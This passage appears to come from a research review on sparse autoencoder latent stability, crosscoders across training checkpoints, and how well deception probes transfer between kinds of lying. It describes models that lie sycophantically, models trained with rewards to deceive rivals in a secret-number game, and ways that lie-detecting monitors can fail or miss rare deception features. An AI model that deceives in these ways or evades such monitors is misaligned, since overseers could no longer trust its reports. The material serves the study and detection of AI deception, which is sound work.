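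Agreement between seeds also depends on the settings. It fell with more latents and more active latents per input, and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than SAEs with a fixed limit on active latents. Earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries had reported more than 90% agreement. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reviews this research and concludes that often fewer than half the latents stay the same across seeds, although broader groups of related latents may be more consistent. It recommends that researchers report the share of latents that stay the same alongside the reconstruction loss.

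The amount of training data matters too. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million. In one design for Gemma 2 2B, 66.6% of the latents in the 5-million-token SAE matched the same reference latent by both encoder and decoder, but only 2.2% also passed the cut-off of 0.7. With 50 million tokens, these figures rose to 83.5% and 28.9%. Yet even the 5-million-token SAE reconstructed activations almost as well as the reference, so good reconstruction does not guarantee that another training run would find the same latents.

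Ghosh and colleagues' examples show that two latents can be partners without being similar. In one low-similarity pair, the first latent fired on the word "average" and nearby statistics, and the second fired on mathematical formatting. In a high-similarity pair, both fired on comparative words, such as those that come before "than". A researcher could report that two thirds of these latents match or that almost none do, depending on whether a match requires similarity.

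Some of the disagreement may come from counting single latents when the stable unit is a group. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tests this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, while the other twenty all lay in a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the eighty almost perfectly but divided up the plane differently each time. If real orphans arise this way, that would favour a coarser grain for those features, because the plane would be reproducible while its individual latents would not.

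### What stays the same as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues expected more agreement than the seed experiments suggest. According to the theorems described earlier, a larger dictionary should keep the common features of a smaller one and add rarer ones. To test this, they trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, using 90 million texts.

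They looked for matches between the dictionary of 4,096 latents and each of the five larger ones, using the same cut-off of 0.7. In the Google model, 72.6% of the directions had a match at every size, compared with 69.4% in the Nvidia model. When they compared firing patterns instead of directions, the figures fell to 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents persisted more often than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

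K-means, a standard clustering method that places each text in exactly one of a chosen number of clusters, gave a different result on the same data. Its clusters got steadily smaller as their number grew, while the larger SAEs kept about as many broad latents as the smaller ones and added a long tail of narrow ones. So broad groups do not persist under every method of grouping.

It also conflicts less with the seed experiments than it first appears to. The Google model has about 3,000 persistent directions, roughly 2% of the largest dictionary. Most are common features, which dictionaries trained from different seeds also tend to share. The test provides little evidence about the remaining latents in the largest dictionary, where Paulo and Belrose's results suggest the most disagreement.

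Peng and colleagues ran a harder test by changing the training data. They trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and another that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the directions had a match in the dictionary trained on another collection. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activations vary most, at most 15% matched, and usually about 1%. The SAEs therefore captured something the collections had in common, though a large share of the latents had no match in every comparison.

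To test the remaining prediction, about hierarchies, the researchers used three sets of labels with known levels: the opening letters of words, the locations of cities and the biological classification of species. For each label, they found the latent that predicted it best and measured its F1 score, which falls if the latent misses cases or gives false positives. On average, labels at every level scored highest in dictionaries of about 65,000 or 131,000 latents. The large dictionaries had therefore gained narrow latents without losing the broad ones.

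The prefix "a" shows how a broad latent can disappear and return as the dictionary grows. In the dictionary of 512, one latent fired on at least 88% of the examples for each of the prefixes "ah", "ab", "ap" and "as". In the dictionary of 2,048, the broadest latent still fired on every "ah" example but only 24% of "ab", 34% of "ap" and 39% of "as", because narrower latents fired on the rest instead. In the largest dictionary, a single latent again fired on at least 93% of the examples for each prefix, even though the narrower prefixes also had separate latents. The dip in coverage disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active latents as the largest.

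These results are the best evidence so far that some of a dictionary's granularity comes from the model. But they come from embedding models, and they cover prefixes, cities and species, which, unlike deception, have agreed hierarchies to check against. The number of matching latents also depends on the correlation cut-off. Between the largest dictionaries for the two embedding models, about 11,000 latents had matching firing patterns at a cut-off of 0.7, and about 27,000 did at 0.5.

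### Direction, firing and effect

A researcher must decide what to compare before choosing a cut-off. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) set out three measures in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* and prove that the measures can disagree.

The first compares directions by cosine similarity. The second, co-activation, compares firing patterns. If h₁ and h₂ are the strengths of two latents on a text, and E is the average over many texts, it is

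$$\rho = \frac{E[h_1 h_2]}{\sqrt{E[h_1^2]\,E[h_2^2]}}$$

Co-activation is 0 if the two latents never fire together and 1 if their strengths always keep the same ratio. Like the Jaccard coefficient, it ignores shared absences, which here are texts where neither latent fires. Otherwise almost any two latents would seem alike, because most latents don't fire on most texts. The third measure compares the latents' effects on the model's output. Researchers remove each latent's contribution from the activation, record how the output changes and calculate how closely the two changes point in the same direction, averaged over texts.

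Two latents can have identical directions but never fire together, for example if one fires when a feature is weak and the other when it is strong. They can also have perpendicular directions but always fire together, as might happen if every refusal came with an apology. Nearly identical directions can even have opposite effects. Suppose two directions share a large component that later layers ignore and differ in a small component that later layers respond to. Their cosine similarity could be 0.98, yet removing one could push the output the opposite way from removing the other.

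Feature splitting makes the conflict easy to calculate. In Suvorikova and colleagues' model, a parent latent fires with strength z, and a larger dictionary replaces it with children that have the same direction. Each child fires with the parent's strength on its own set of texts and is silent on the rest. If a child's texts hold a share s of the parent's average squared strength, the top of the formula is s times E[z²] and the bottom is √s times E[z²]. The co-activation of parent and child is therefore

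$$\rho = \sqrt{s}$$

An even two-way split gives each child a similarity to the parent of √(1/2), or 0.71, and an even three-way split gives √(1/3), or 0.58. With an illustrative cut-off of 0.7, both children of the two-way split would match the parent and none of the children of the three-way split would, although the splits differ only in the number of parts. An uneven split, with shares of 90% and 10%, gives 0.95 and 0.32, so a researcher would say that the parent had survived and that an unrelated latent had appeared next to it.

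The table compares these cases. The effects hold if the model's output depends linearly on the activation, which is only approximately true of real networks.

| Pair of latents | Direction | Firing | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent and child, even two-way split | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Parent and child, even three-way split | 1 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Two children of the same parent | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Perpendicular, always firing in proportion | 0 | 1 | from −1 to 1 |
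| Nearly parallel, always firing in proportion, opposite effects | 0.98 | 1 | −1 |

In the effect column, two children of the same parent score 0 because they never fire on the same text, even though each changes the output in the same way when it fires. Testing whether two latents have the same function would require comparing how they change the output separately from when they fire.

Suvorikova and colleagues calculate how much of one latent corresponds to another, instead of making a yes-or-no match. They give each latent a weight equal to its share of the dictionary's total squared strength. They then move all the weight from one dictionary to the other, keeping it as far as possible between latents that often fire together. When a latent splits in the model above, its weight divides among the children according to their shares, so the result doesn't depend on a cut-off. In two SAEs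 trained on a tiny model of children's stories, each dictionary had a latent for words such as "mom" and "dad". Almost 99% of the first latent's weight went to the second, but this made up only 55% of the second latent's weight. The first was therefore close to being part of the second, a relationship that a yes-or-no match can't describe.

Any comparison based on firing also depends on the texts used, as the bacterial comparison depended on the genomes. Suvorikova and colleagues found that the same dictionaries for the children's-story model disagreed about 2.6% more on stories about families than on stories about animals. The difference was clear in that model, but in three larger models it was too small to distinguish from zero with ten seeds.

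Rare and weak latents caused a disproportionate share of the disagreement. Across three larger models and two dictionary sizes, the latents holding the lowest 10% of total squared strength accounted for 28–40% of the measured distance between dictionaries. A latent for a model's own deception is probably rare, so it could be among them. Two teams could then train equally accurate dictionaries on the same model, and only one might find a latent to build the monitor on.

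## Grouping by descent, in organisms and in training

Grouping animals by overall similarity can put crocodiles with lizards, although crocodiles' closest living relatives are birds. Willi Hennig, a German entomologist, argued in 1950 that biologists should classify organisms by descent instead. His approach, now called cladistics, spread after an English version of his book, *Phylogenetic Systematics*, appeared in 1966. An equivalent for neural networks would group features by how they arose during training.

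### Hennig's method

Hennig accepted only some resemblances as evidence for grouping species together. Lizards and crocodiles both lack feathers, but so do frogs and fish. The common ancestor of all four had no feathers, so this resemblance can't show that lizards and crocodiles are closer to each other than to birds. A resemblance counts only if the trait first appeared in an ancestor shared only by members of the proposed group. Biologists call this a shared derived trait.

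Hennig also required groups to be monophyletic. Reptiles in the everyday sense are not, because the group leaves out birds, which also descend from the first reptiles.

To apply the method, a biologist has to know which version of each trait is ancestral, and usually finds out by looking at an organism that branched off earlier, such as a frog. Suppose a frog scores 0 on all eight traits in the earlier table of the lizard, the crocodile and the bird. We can then count the changes each possible family tree requires and prefer the tree with the fewest, a rule known as parsimony.

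| Closest relatives | Changes in the two traits crocodile and bird share | Changes in the six flight traits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile and bird | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Lizard and crocodile | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Lizard and bird | 4 | 6 | 10 |

If the crocodile and the bird are closest relatives, each trait they share arose once, in their common ancestor. On the other trees, each arose twice, or arose once and then disappeared in the lizard. The flight traits need six changes on any tree, because only the bird has them. They dominated the distances between the animals but don't affect the choice of tree, so grouping by descent pairs the crocodile with the bird, while grouping by similarity paired it with the lizard.

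Recoding the six flight traits as one also changed the grouping by similarity. With parsimony, it lowers the totals to 3, 5 and 5 changes, and the crocodile still joins the bird by a margin of two. But the parsimony result depends on the ancestral state. If the ancestor had scored 1 on every trait, grouping the lizard with the crocodile would need 8 changes and grouping the crocodile with the bird would need 14. A cladist therefore still relies on an assumption about history, but fossils and other relatives can test it.

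### Homology and convergence

A trait that two organisms share is homologous if they inherited it from a common ancestor, and convergent if it arose separately in each. The wings of birds and bats are homologous as forelimbs, because their common ancestor had forelimbs, but convergent as wings, because that ancestor could not fly. Whether a trait is homologous can therefore depend on how finely a biologist describes it.

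Convergence can mislead a cladist too. Mammals, birds and crocodiles all have four-chambered hearts, and someone who looked only at hearts might group the three together. Many other traits contradict this grouping, which is how biologists know that mammals evolved theirs separately. Comparing traits this way fails if convergent traits outnumber the informative ones. Joseph Felsenstein showed in 1978 that when some lineages change much faster than others, adding data can make parsimony more likely to select the wrong tree. Biologists now mostly build trees with statistical models of how traits and DNA change.

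The distinction affects how to interpret features that recur in different networks. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries on two small models with different random starting points and matched each latent in one to the most similar latent in the other. The median correlation between firing patterns was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched individual neurons. The two models shared no trained ancestor, so the similarity is due to convergence. Biologists don't treat convergence as evidence of kinship, but it is evidence that the training data and the task favour those features, just as the repeated evolution of wings suggests that flight is useful.

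A chat model, by contrast, starts from the weights of its base model, so the two can have homologous features, meaning features that the chat model inherited from the base model. Comparing the two models can show what training did to a feature, which comparing unrelated models cannot.

### How cladistics displaced phenetics

Cladists and pheneticists argued through the 1970s about which method gave better classifications. Pheneticists held that a good classification should be stable, meaning that new traits should not change it much. Mary Mickevich tested both methods by this standard in *Taxonomic Congruence* (1978), classifying the same organisms from different sets of traits. The cladistic classifications agreed with each other more closely than the phenetic ones did.

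James Rohlf, Robert Sokal and Donald Colless replied that the outcome depended on how the researcher coded the traits and measured agreement between trees. Their reanalyses found no consistent advantage for cladistics. The two sides reached different conclusions from the same data on a group of shore-dwelling bugs. Researchers had to make the same kind of choices to measure stability as they did to measure similarity.

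Cladistics prevailed mainly for other reasons. The order in which lineages split is a fact about the past, so a proposed tree, unlike a summary of similarities, can be wrong about what happened. DNA sequencing then supplied far more evidence about that order. Most biologists now expect named groups above the species level to be monophyletic.

The pheneticists were still right about a good deal. Cladists adopted their insistence on explicit procedures that a computer could repeat, and Sokal himself helped devise an early method of building trees by counting changes. Cladists also start from similarity, because they must notice that two bones correspond before they can ask whether the bones have a common origin. Classifying by descent also discards some useful information. A crocodile is cold-blooded, like a lizard, so a biologist who wants to predict its body temperature would do better to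 group it with lizards than with birds. Someone building a monitor might likewise care more about which features behave alike than about how they arose.

### A tree does not choose a level

Even a perfect family tree does not show which of its groups are species. If every branching produces two lineages, a tree with n populations at its tips contains n − 1 groups of two or more populations. A tree of the 48 land snail populations discussed earlier would contain 47 such groups, all of them monophyletic.

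Hennig suggested ranking larger groups by age, so that all groups of the same rank would have originated in the same period, but someone would still have to choose the periods. For species, he looked for the point where a network of interbreeding organisms splits into branches, which again requires the interbreeding test, with its difficulties. Similarly, a complete history of how deception features formed in a network could show that features for bluffs and forgeries both came from a more general one, but not whether a monitor needs one detector or two.

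### Dictionary size is not ancestry

The narrow latents in a large SAE dictionary do not develop out of the broad latent in a small one. Researchers usually train each dictionary separately from random weights, and all the dictionaries describe the same finished network. Arranging them by size produces what looks like a family tree, with one broad latent at the top and narrower ones below, but its levels do not represent stages in time.

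The latents do not form a tree either, because some merge as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues' smallest dictionary had three latents for words in technical writing. Larger dictionaries separated these by subject, and separated "the" from "a". The finer latents reflected differences in the model's predictions. One for "the" in mathematical prose made words such as "denominator" and "theorem" more likely, while a narrower one for machine learning did the same for "dataset" and "classifier". However, the links between latents depended on a similarity cut-off of about 0.4, which the researchers chose partly to keep the diagram small enough to read.

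A dictionary with fewer latents than features can also merge features that often occur together, because this lowers its reconstruction error. Shi and colleagues describe this fault, called hedging, which gets worse as the dictionary shrinks. But the network itself may merge correlated features, in which case the combined latent describes it correctly. Reconstruction error alone is not enough to tell whether the dictionary or the network merged the features.

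Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Trees Are Not Enough*, allow for these more complicated patterns by letting a latent have no parent, one parent or several. Their method compares whole sets of candidate parents. It accepts a set only if the parents are usually active when the child is, together they account for much of the child's contribution, and the child still adds something of its own. On artificial data with a known structure, it recovered every set of parents. Unlike a tree, it could assign both parents to the forged-invoices latent in the earlier example.

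Biological lineages can also merge, as they did in the ancestry of the reticulated giraffe. But the giraffe's ancestors lived before it, whereas a parent in Shen and colleagues' graph is a related latent in the same dictionary. The graph shows how latents are related in meaning and use, not which came first.

### Following features through training

Training is a better counterpart to descent, because each version of a network develops from the one before. Developers of some open models publish checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at different points in training. Training a separate SAE on each checkpoint would bring back the matching problem, since dictionaries differ even when the network stays the same. Researchers therefore use a crosscoder, a single dictionary trained on several versions of a network at once.

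Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, define it as follows. The same text produces an activation x_c at each checkpoint c, and the crosscoder computes

$$f = \sigma\Big(\sum_{c} W^{c}_{enc}\,x_c + b_{enc}\Big)$$

$$\hat{x}_c = W^{c}_{dec}\,f + b^{c}_{dec}$$

All checkpoints share one list of latent strengths, f, but each latent has a separate direction at each checkpoint, and these directions can differ in length. If a latent's direction is close to zero length at the first checkpoint and long at the last, the feature probably appeared in between.

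Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on three families of open models and looked for latents that help the models make verbs agree with their subjects. To measure a latent's importance at a checkpoint, they estimated how much switching it off would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb. After a billion tokens of training, the important latents in Pythia 1B included detectors for word fragments such as "-ans" and for the noun "woman". By 4 billion tokens, they included one for plural nouns that refer to people. New grammatical latents kept appearing after the model's accuracy had levelled off.

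The researchers also studied BLOOM 1B, which was trained on text in many languages. Many of its early latents responded to only one language, such as one for main verbs in English. Later checkpoints relied more on latents that covered several languages, including one for proper nouns. Bayazit and colleagues describe this as language-specific features merging into cross-lingual ones. The change was smaller for Hindi, whose overlap with other languages came mostly from punctuation and other simple features.

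It is less clear that individual features merged. This crosscoder gives each latent one pattern of firing for all checkpoints, and only the latent's direction can change. If an English feature gradually came to cover French, the crosscoder could represent this only by letting one latent fade while another grew. The result would look the same if the model had dropped the English feature and built a new one. The method can show when features start or stop mattering, but not, by itself, which earlier feature a later one came from.

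Later work follows more of the training process. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) found that most features begin to form around one point in training, and that more complex ones come later. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) applies crosscoders to models that learn a series of tasks, to see how each new task changes existing features.

He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted one dictionary to 32 checkpoints of each model. In their version, a latent can apply to more or fewer tokens as training proceeds, so it can represent some broadening or narrowing directly. The dictionary covers only the output weights, which convert the last activation into a score for each possible next token. In the Pythia models, these weights reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through training.

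They also found that a model's behaviour can lag behind what it represents. Given the words "The keys to the cabinet", an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B gave "is" a higher probability than "are". When He and colleagues combined the checkpoint's activation with the output weights of the finished model, "are" became more probable. The activation already contained the information needed to choose the right verb, but the early output weights did not express it. Dating a deception feature by the model's first deceptive answers could therefore place its origin too late.

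### From base model to chat model

Post-training, which turns a base model into a chat model, is the stage of training that matters most for safety. It leaves some concepts almost unchanged. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested truth probes on Llama 3.1 8B with random weights and got AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58. With the trained base model's weights, every probe scored 1.0, so the truth direction must have formed during pretraining.

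Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared base and chat versions of the same models and found that their truth directions for simple facts were very similar. When tested on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the base version and a probe trained on the chat version differed in accuracy by less than four percentage points on each of six datasets. The chat model's truth direction is a good candidate for a homologous feature in the biologists' sense.

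Refusal changed much more. Du and colleagues found that the base model's refusal direction had little in common with the chat model's and mostly did not work as a substitute. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares three post-training methods applied to the same base models, so the resulting models are like sister lineages. Each method produced a refusal direction different from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained with its method had several refusal directions from different stages of training, many of them still active at the end. At least some of the granularity of refusal therefore comes from the developer's choice of training method.

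A crosscoder can make a concept inherited from the base model look new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. A standard crosscoder with an L1 penalty produced 3,176 latents that seemed to exist only in the chat model. Most no longer looked chat-only in a closer test, which measured how well each latent could explain the base model's activations.

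The penalty itself causes part of the problem. It multiplies a latent's strength by the combined length of its two directions. Suppose both models have a concept, and each represents it with a direction of length 1. A single common latent of strength f incurs a penalty of

$$f\,(1+1) = 2f$$

Two latents that always fire together, one for each model, incur

$$f\,(1+0) + f\,(0+1) = 2f$$

The training loss is the same whether the crosscoder represents an inherited concept with one shared latent or with a pair of latents, one for each model. The concept can therefore appear to have been lost from the base model and gained in the chat model. Minder and colleagues found such pairs with identical directions. Limiting the number of active latents helps, because a pair uses two of the available places and a shared latent uses one. With this limit, some of the crosscoder's latents did seem specific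 to the chat model, including one for false information and several for refusal that responded to different triggers.

### Does truth divide during post-training?

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) report the result closest to a concept dividing. They trained probes on true and false statements of several ordinary kinds, such as facts and definitions, then tested them on sycophantic lying, in which a model drops its own answer to agree with a user. The probes detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version. Probes trained separately on each kind of lie also had less similar directions in the chat version.

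This could mean that the base model had one concept of falsehood and post-training divided it. But the two kinds of lie might already have had separate directions, which then moved further apart. A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose every lie shifts the activation by an amount g along a common direction. Each kind of lie also shifts it by an amount s along a direction of its own, and all these directions are perpendicular. The cosine similarity between the total shifts for two kinds of lie is then

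$$\frac{g^2}{g^2+s^2}$$

If g and s are both 1, the similarity is 0.5. If post-training doubles s, the similarity falls to 0.2, although the common direction is unchanged and no concept has split.

The evidence fits this second account better. In the base model, the score of 0.74 was well below the scores above 0.95 that probes reached on the kind of lie they were trained on, so sycophantic lies were already partly distinct. A probe trained on every kind of lie together also worked well on the chat model, so the different kinds still shared a direction there. If the direction for simple facts hardly moves, as Du and colleagues found, the direction for sycophantic lies may account for most of the movement.

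The size of the change is uncertain too. In two Qwen models, the same shift appeared only when Ying and colleagues penalised large probe weights more heavily. Chat models are also more sycophantic than base models, and a difference in behaviour can look like a difference in representation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes such a case. A truth probe ranked every pair the wrong way round (an AUROC of 0.000) on a model that had learned to deceive through rewards, but scored at least 0.985 on a model that had only been told to deceive. This apparent effect of training disappeared when the comparison matched how the models behaved. Models that followed the instruction on every relevant trial also reversed the probe's ranking.

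### An experiment that could show a concept dividing

Researchers would have to observe the undivided concept first to show that deception divides during training. They could give the same texts, containing several kinds of deception, to many checkpoints from early training to the finished chat model. At every checkpoint, they would train one probe for each kind and another for all kinds together. They would also remove the common direction and check whether any kind could still be detected, then alter each direction and see which kinds of deceptive behaviour changed. When comparing checkpoints, they would have to match them on how often the model deceives.

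| What happens in training | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One concept divides | One direction carries all kinds of deception, and nothing is detectable without it | Each kind has a direction that affects mainly that kind |
| Existing directions move apart | Each kind already has some direction of its own | The same directions remain, but are less alike |
| New features replace an old one | One direction carries all kinds | The old direction fades, and the new ones do not depend on it |

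The first and last possibilities would be hard to tell apart by observation alone. Researchers could return to an early checkpoint and continue training while blocking the general direction. The later directions should form late or not at all if they develop from the general one, but should form anyway if they replace it. A control run would block an unrelated direction of similar strength, in case the interference itself slows learning. Repeating the runs with the training data in a different order would show whether the concept always divides in the same place.

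Refusal would be easier to study than deception because it is easy to recognise in the output. But a base model seldom refuses, so a refusal feature may descend from a feature for something else, such as harmful requests or people in stories saying no. Feathers also began with a different function, since they evolved before birds could fly.

Nobody appears to have published this experiment for either concept. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) reports the nearest result, from a small open model, OLMo-2 1B. The refusal direction was negligible in the base version, present after the first stage of post-training, and closely aligned across later stages. This narrows down when the direction appeared, but we still don't know whether it grew out of an earlier feature.

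## Tests of deception probes across kinds of lying

Researchers can also look for divisions in a trained model without knowing how its features formed. A probe trained on one kind of lie, such as bluffs, should also detect others, such as forgeries, if the model represents deception as one thing, but should miss them if the model represents each kind separately. Success on data unlike the training data is called transfer.

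Deception probes usually transfer only partly from one kind of lying to another. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) trained probes on each of six sets of honest and deceptive replies, using Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The probes averaged an AUROC of 0.983 within the same set and 0.732 on the other five. In six of the 30 cross-set pairings, the AUROC was below 0.5, meaning the probe tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

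### Why a failed transfer proves little

A probe learns whatever separates its training examples, which may not be deception. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows this in a simple game where the model knows a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true answer and the answer the game calls for are the same with an ally and opposite with a rival, so a probe trained only on ally conversations could be tracking either. In a version of Gemma 2 9B trained with rewards to deceive rivals, the ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true number on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

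Another probe could easily read the true number while the model was lying, so the 0.006 result alone does not show that the model represents truth differently when it lies, or not at all. However, the successful probe had about twice as many training examples, and because the number appeared in the prompt, it may have been reading a copy.

Published probes have a similar fault. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked a model for the sum of 7 and 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They compared a true answer that broke the rule, "(13)", with a false one that followed it, "[11]". All but one of the probes they took from earlier work scored below 0.5 on such pairs. The probes had apparently learned to detect disobedience, because a model trained to be honest is usually disobeying when it lies.

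### Sixteen kinds of deceptive instruction

Natarajan and colleagues used 23 pairs of instructions, 16 for kinds of deception and 7 for harmless behaviour such as joking or role-playing. Honest and deceptive examples differed only in the instruction, so the white-lie probe's training data contained no actual white lies. The probe learned to distinguish activations on ordinary facts when the instruction was to tell white lies from those when the instruction was to be plain and truthful.

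Choosing the best probe for each of the ten test sets raised the average AUROC by 0.108 over the generic probe, but the gains were uneven. When the model had to convince a user of something false, the generic probe scored 0.984 and the best specialised one 0.985. Nearly a third of the average gain came from one set, lies about well-known facts told under pressure, where the generic probe scored 0.374 and a probe for dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

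Choosing the best probe after seeing the results could inflate the gain. If sixteen probes were equally good on a test set, and chance moved each measured AUROC by about 0.05 either way, independently of the others, the highest would be about 0.09 above their true level. The real inflation is probably smaller, because the probes scored the same texts and many gave similar scores. But some of the test sets were small, and one had only 54 replies.

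Natarajan and colleagues checked for this by choosing the best probe on half of a test set and ranking all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the rankings were not just noise.

They also generated a new test set for each of the sixteen kinds, so they could specify in advance which probe matched each set. The matching probe ranked in the top three for eight kinds, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the generic probe for twelve. But many of the other probes also did well on several of these sets, including evasion and forgery, which suggests that the probes share a signal.

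Of the factors the researchers varied, the choice of instruction mattered most by far, explaining 70.6% of the variation in performance across 2,000 probes, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect different kinds of deceptive intent. However, each kind had only one pair of instructions, so the kind of deception and the wording always changed together, and the result doesn't show which property of the instructions is responsible.

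### One probe for every kind of falsehood

Ying and colleagues tested five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, ethics, and facts within fiction, such as Frodo carrying the Ring to Mordor. A probe trained on any one of these in Llama 3.3 70B worked well on the other four.

Two kinds of lying were exceptions, and probes trained on the five kinds of truth scored only about 0.55 on each. To collect sycophantic lies, the researchers asked the model a science question, then repeated it after a supposed expert had endorsed a different answer. They counted the reply as a lie if the model switched to the expert's answer. For "expectation-inverted" lies, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted its true statements as the lies, because the user did not expect them.

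The sycophancy result is the more informative of the two. A probe for literal truth should fail on the inverted set, where the labels are reversed. A probe trained on that set scored about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements, as we would expect if it had learned to classify true statements as false and false ones as true.

The joint probe, trained on all kinds of lie together, performed about as well as the best separate probes. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on one kind fails to find it, but a joint probe could also succeed if the kinds had nothing in common.

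Suppose that k kinds of lie each shift the activation by a distance s, in directions that are all perpendicular. Adding these directions together gives a probe whose score rises for every kind. If activations also vary at random by σ in every direction, its AUROC on each kind is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sigma\sqrt{2k}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With s equal to 6σ and eight kinds, a probe for one kind scores 1.00 on that kind and 0.50 on the others, while the joint probe scores 0.93 on all eight. Ying and colleagues themselves suggest that their general directions may be sums of narrower ones.

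### Erasing directions

Erasure can test this possibility. Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the kinds of lying together, then subtracted from each activation its component along the probe's direction. They trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the process. Each of the first five directions worked across all the kinds, and the first one's accuracy ranged from 0.85 to 1.00.

In the example with eight perpendicular directions, only one such direction could exist, because any direction perpendicular to the sum of the eight that gives one kind of lie a higher score must give another kind a lower one. Ying and colleagues' result rules out that simple case. Either the kinds of falsehood have something in common, or each has several directions of its own.

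The researchers then removed the general directions, along with others that worked for large groups of kinds of lying, and trained probes on one kind at a time. Each of the resulting specific directions was accurate for its own kind and mostly close to chance for the others.

To find directions of intermediate generality, the researchers used another method, LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to tell true from false for one chosen kind of truth. If all kinds used the same direction, this would have made the others undetectable too. New probes for the remaining kinds were still perfect on the kind they were trained on, but they now transferred to some kinds and failed on others, depending on which kind LEACE had erased. If every kind had a separate direction, probes would not have transferred between kinds even before the erasure.

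Ying and colleagues fitted a model of overlapping groups of directions to these results. It assigned the most weight to groups shared by three to six kinds of lying. The fit included a penalty that counts a shared group once, however many kinds use it, and so favours shared directions over specific ones. Even so, most of the weight did not go to a group shared by all the kinds, although the model allowed one.

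The specific directions may also reflect differences between the datasets rather than between kinds of truth. A language model wrote the statements for four of the five kinds, and it might have written false logical statements in a different style from false geographical ones. A probe could learn that style, do well on held-out statements from the same dataset and fail on other datasets. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their data may contain such cues. A second dataset for each kind, written in a different way, would show whether a specific direction depends on the kind of truth or the dataset.

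### Comparing the directions of two probes

It is tempting to skip the transfer test and just compare the probes' directions. Ying and colleagues found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide. It explained 56% of the variation in transfer (an R² of 0.56), while a version weighted by how much activations vary explained 98%. For probes with weights w_A and w_B, the weighted version is

$$\frac{w_A^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_A}\;\sqrt{w_B^{\top}\,\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

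where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much they vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together.

Suppose two probes in a two-dimensional space have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). These weights point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.8. But if activations vary by 10 along the first dimension and only 0.1 along the second, the second weight hardly affects either score. The weighted similarity is 0.998, and the two probes would rank almost all texts in the same order. Ying and colleagues' activations had 8,192 dimensions, but most of the variation lay along fewer than 100 directions, so probes could differ in many ways that hardly affected their scores.

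The weighted formula is also the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. This makes the 98% less surprising, because a probe whose scores closely follow those of an accurate probe will be accurate too. Calculating this correlation requires a probe already trained on the target kind of lie, so it cannot predict whether a monitor will catch a kind of lie for which nobody has collected examples. It is mainly useful here for showing that nearly perpendicular probe directions are weak evidence for separate concepts.

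### Leaving one kind out

A more demanding test is to train a probe on several kinds of lie and test it on a kind left out of training. In the example with perpendicular directions, a probe built from seven kinds would score 0.5 on the eighth. Al Zami and colleagues trained on five of their six sets at a time and averaged 0.850 on the one left out, compared with 0.732 when training on a single set. Their sets therefore share something, which could be deception or another recurring cue.

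One set, in which the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer, was much harder than the others. Without this set, the average rose to 0.915. Nearly all the lies in this set are denials of knowledge, so a rule that flags every denial would score 0.916 without using activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked only at replies consisting of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were honest.

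With the wording fixed, directions built from deceptive and honest role-play scored about 0.72, below the 0.733 that marked the top 2.5% of 1,000 random directions. The researchers also built a knowledge direction by contrasting questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, each followed by the same denial. This direction scored 0.793. It also beat the random directions on Mistral Small and, narrowly, on Qwen 2.5 72B, but not on Gemma 3 27B. The lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so topic may explain part of the result. If the result holds up, the detectable part of this kind of lie is the model's knowledge of the answer, which is also present when the model answers honestly.

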